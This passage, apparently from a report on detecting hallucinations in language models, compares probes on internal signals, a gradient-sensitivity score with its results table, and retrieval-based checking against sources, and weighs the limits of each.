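In both cases, the two models share most of the remaining errors, and users would see these as answers that two models had confirmed. The danger is greater if the second model acts as a judge. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites an audit by Kuai and colleagues in which judges whose errors depended more on the first model's errors also tended to endorse its answers too readily.

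### Do internal signals detect falsehood or only unfamiliarity?

A probe can score well at detecting errors without detecting falsehood itself. It learns whatever separates right answers from wrong ones in its training data, and wrong answers often concern obscure subjects. A probe that detected only obscurity would be useful on trivia, but it would classify a common myth as true and a little-known fact as false.

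Tan and colleagues found that probes on two 3-billion-parameter models that only read Qwen2.5-7B's answers scored 0.813, against 0.825 for the probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself. The gap should be much larger if the probe on Qwen2.5-7B relied on something that only the answering model had, such as a trace of the right answer. Much of the signal therefore probably comes from the question and the answer as any language model would process them. It could reflect how plausible the answer is, or simply how difficult the subject is.

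Probes also lose accuracy on new subjects. In tests by Tan and colleagues, probes trained on either SciQ or TriviaQA stayed well above chance on consistent errors from the other dataset, so they learned something general. But both datasets contain short factual questions, so the tests don't show how well probes would work on legal advice, computer code or widely believed falsehoods.

Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, proposed a signal for stubborn hallucinations, their term for errors that a model repeats with high confidence. They hypothesize that when a model learns a fact from many different contexts, many of its parameters support the answer, so small changes to them should matter little, whereas such changes should matter a lot if the model memorized an error from a few noisy examples.

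Testing every parameter would take too much computation, so they disturb the question instead. The method has four steps:

1. The model answers the question, and a separate tool picks out the main name in the answer.
2. The software computes the gradient *g* for that name, which describes how small changes to the parameters of the model's last block of layers would change the name's probability.
3. It adds random noise to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the question's tokens, and computes a new gradient *g*′.
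4. It combines the length of the first gradient with the change in direction:

score = ‖*g*‖ × (1 − cos(*g*, *g*′)).

The cosine is 1 if the two gradients point the same way. If ‖*g*‖ is 2, a cosine of 0.9 gives a score of 0.2, and a cosine of 0.3 gives 1.4. A higher score suggests an error.

To test this on errors that a model repeats, Liew and colleagues sampled five answers per question at temperature 1 and kept only the questions with highly consistent answers. The table gives the AUROC on these questions.

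| Model and questions | Gradient sensitivity | Best other method | Discrete semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, TriviaQA | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Llama-2-7B, SQuAD | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Llama-2-7B, Natural Questions | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Llama-3-8B, TriviaQA | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3-8B, SQuAD | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Llama-3-8B, Natural Questions | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

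The method did best in all six cases, but its lead was large only on SQuAD. On the other datasets, the lead was between half a point and about three points.

The test was also easier than it sounds. If every answer in the group had been unanimous, discrete semantic entropy would have been 0 throughout and its AUROC 0.5. The actual AUROC was 0.58 to 0.76, so some disagreement remained. The researchers also marked answers right or wrong by their similarity to the reference answer, which could accept an answer that differs from it by one letter, such as G12D.

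The theory behind the score also has a gap. It assumes that the gradient is zero on the original question, but the score is multiplied by the length of that gradient, so under this assumption the score would always be zero. Real gradients are not exactly zero, but they shrink as the probability of the model's answer approaches 1, so the score may be weakest for the answers the model gives with the most confidence. Liew and colleagues report that the score correlates strongly (0.855) with a direct measurement of how sensitive the model is to changes in its parameters, and that the amount of noise makes less than 2% difference. However, in their figures for Llama-2-7B on SQuAD, the AUROC varies between 0.69 and 0.80 with the noise level.

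Even if the hypothesis is correct, the score would measure how well the training text supported an answer, not whether the answer is true.

| | Many training texts support the answer | Few training texts support the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is true | Common knowledge, accepted | Rare fact, possibly flagged |
| Answer is false | Common myth, probably accepted | Badly learned detail, flagged |

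Liew and colleagues acknowledge that their method may flag rare true facts, and they argue that this caution is desirable when the stakes are high. They don't discuss common myths, but their hypothesis implies that a falsehood a model has read in thousands of documents should look just like a fact.

The method also needs extra computation for every answer and access to the model's gradients, which rules out commercial chatbots. It depends on finding a name in the answer, so it is poorly suited to code and abstract argument.

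### Checking answers against sources

The remaining option is to compare the answer with a source outside any model. In retrieval, software turns a claim into a search query, finds passages in a collection of documents, and gives them to a model that decides whether they support the claim, contradict it, or do neither. This check doesn't depend on whether the first model's answers vary, so a review article stating that sotorasib targets G12C contradicts the answer G12D even if the model gives that answer every time.

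Outdated answers, such as the name of a former prime minister, most clearly show the advantage of checking a current source, which exposes the error immediately. A second model won't help, because every model trained on similar text will probably give the same old answer. Activations and gradients should also look normal, because the answer was once true and was well supported in the training text.

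Giving a model the right text can make it much more accurate. Llama-2-7B answered three times as many TriviaQA questions correctly with the accompanying passages as without them, though more than a fifth of its answers were still wrong. A real search would help less than these supplied passages because it sometimes finds the wrong page. The *Colombian Law* study also concludes from its voting result that reliability has to come from better models or from grounding (tying answers to source documents). None of the studies by Tan, Hamidieh, Liew and their colleagues compared its methods with a search, so their results don't show how much retrieval would add on consistent errors.

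Retrieval doesn't have to take more computation than sampling. For the 150 biography claims that Farquhar and colleagues checked, semantic entropy required generating 2,700 short answers. Searching once per claim and comparing the claim with five passages would take 150 searches and 750 comparisons. Other burdens of retrieval are harder to count. Someone has to choose the documents and keep them up to date, the user has to wait for the search, and a private question may have to go to an outside search engine.

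Retrieval is least reliable when the sources repeat the misconception. If 90% of the pages on a subject repeat a myth and the software picks three at random, all three will repeat it 73% of the time, and at least two will 97% of the time. The model probably learned the myth from pages like these, so its agreement with them doesn't independently confirm the claim. Restricting the search to reference works avoids much of this problem if their editors have checked the claim. Comparing publication dates also helps with facts that change.

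A search may also find nothing relevant. An obscure person's birthday may not appear in any document, and a lack of contradiction is not evidence that the answer is right. Models tend to invent a different birthday in each sample, though, and repeated sampling detects that. Retrieval also can't check a new calculation that no document contains. If a model repeatedly gets 6 when dividing a third by a half, a calculator can expose the error by returning two thirds.

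The model that compares the claim with the passages may share the first model's misconception, or tend to agree with the answer it is given. Having it answer the question from the passages before it sees the claim should reduce both problems, though it can still misread a passage.

Giving users a link to a source is a much weaker check than having the software compare the answer with the source, because most participants in the Theta experiment never opened a link. A good reference, such as the drug-interaction software described earlier, can also reveal what an answer leaves out, which a second sample or a gradient cannot do reliably.
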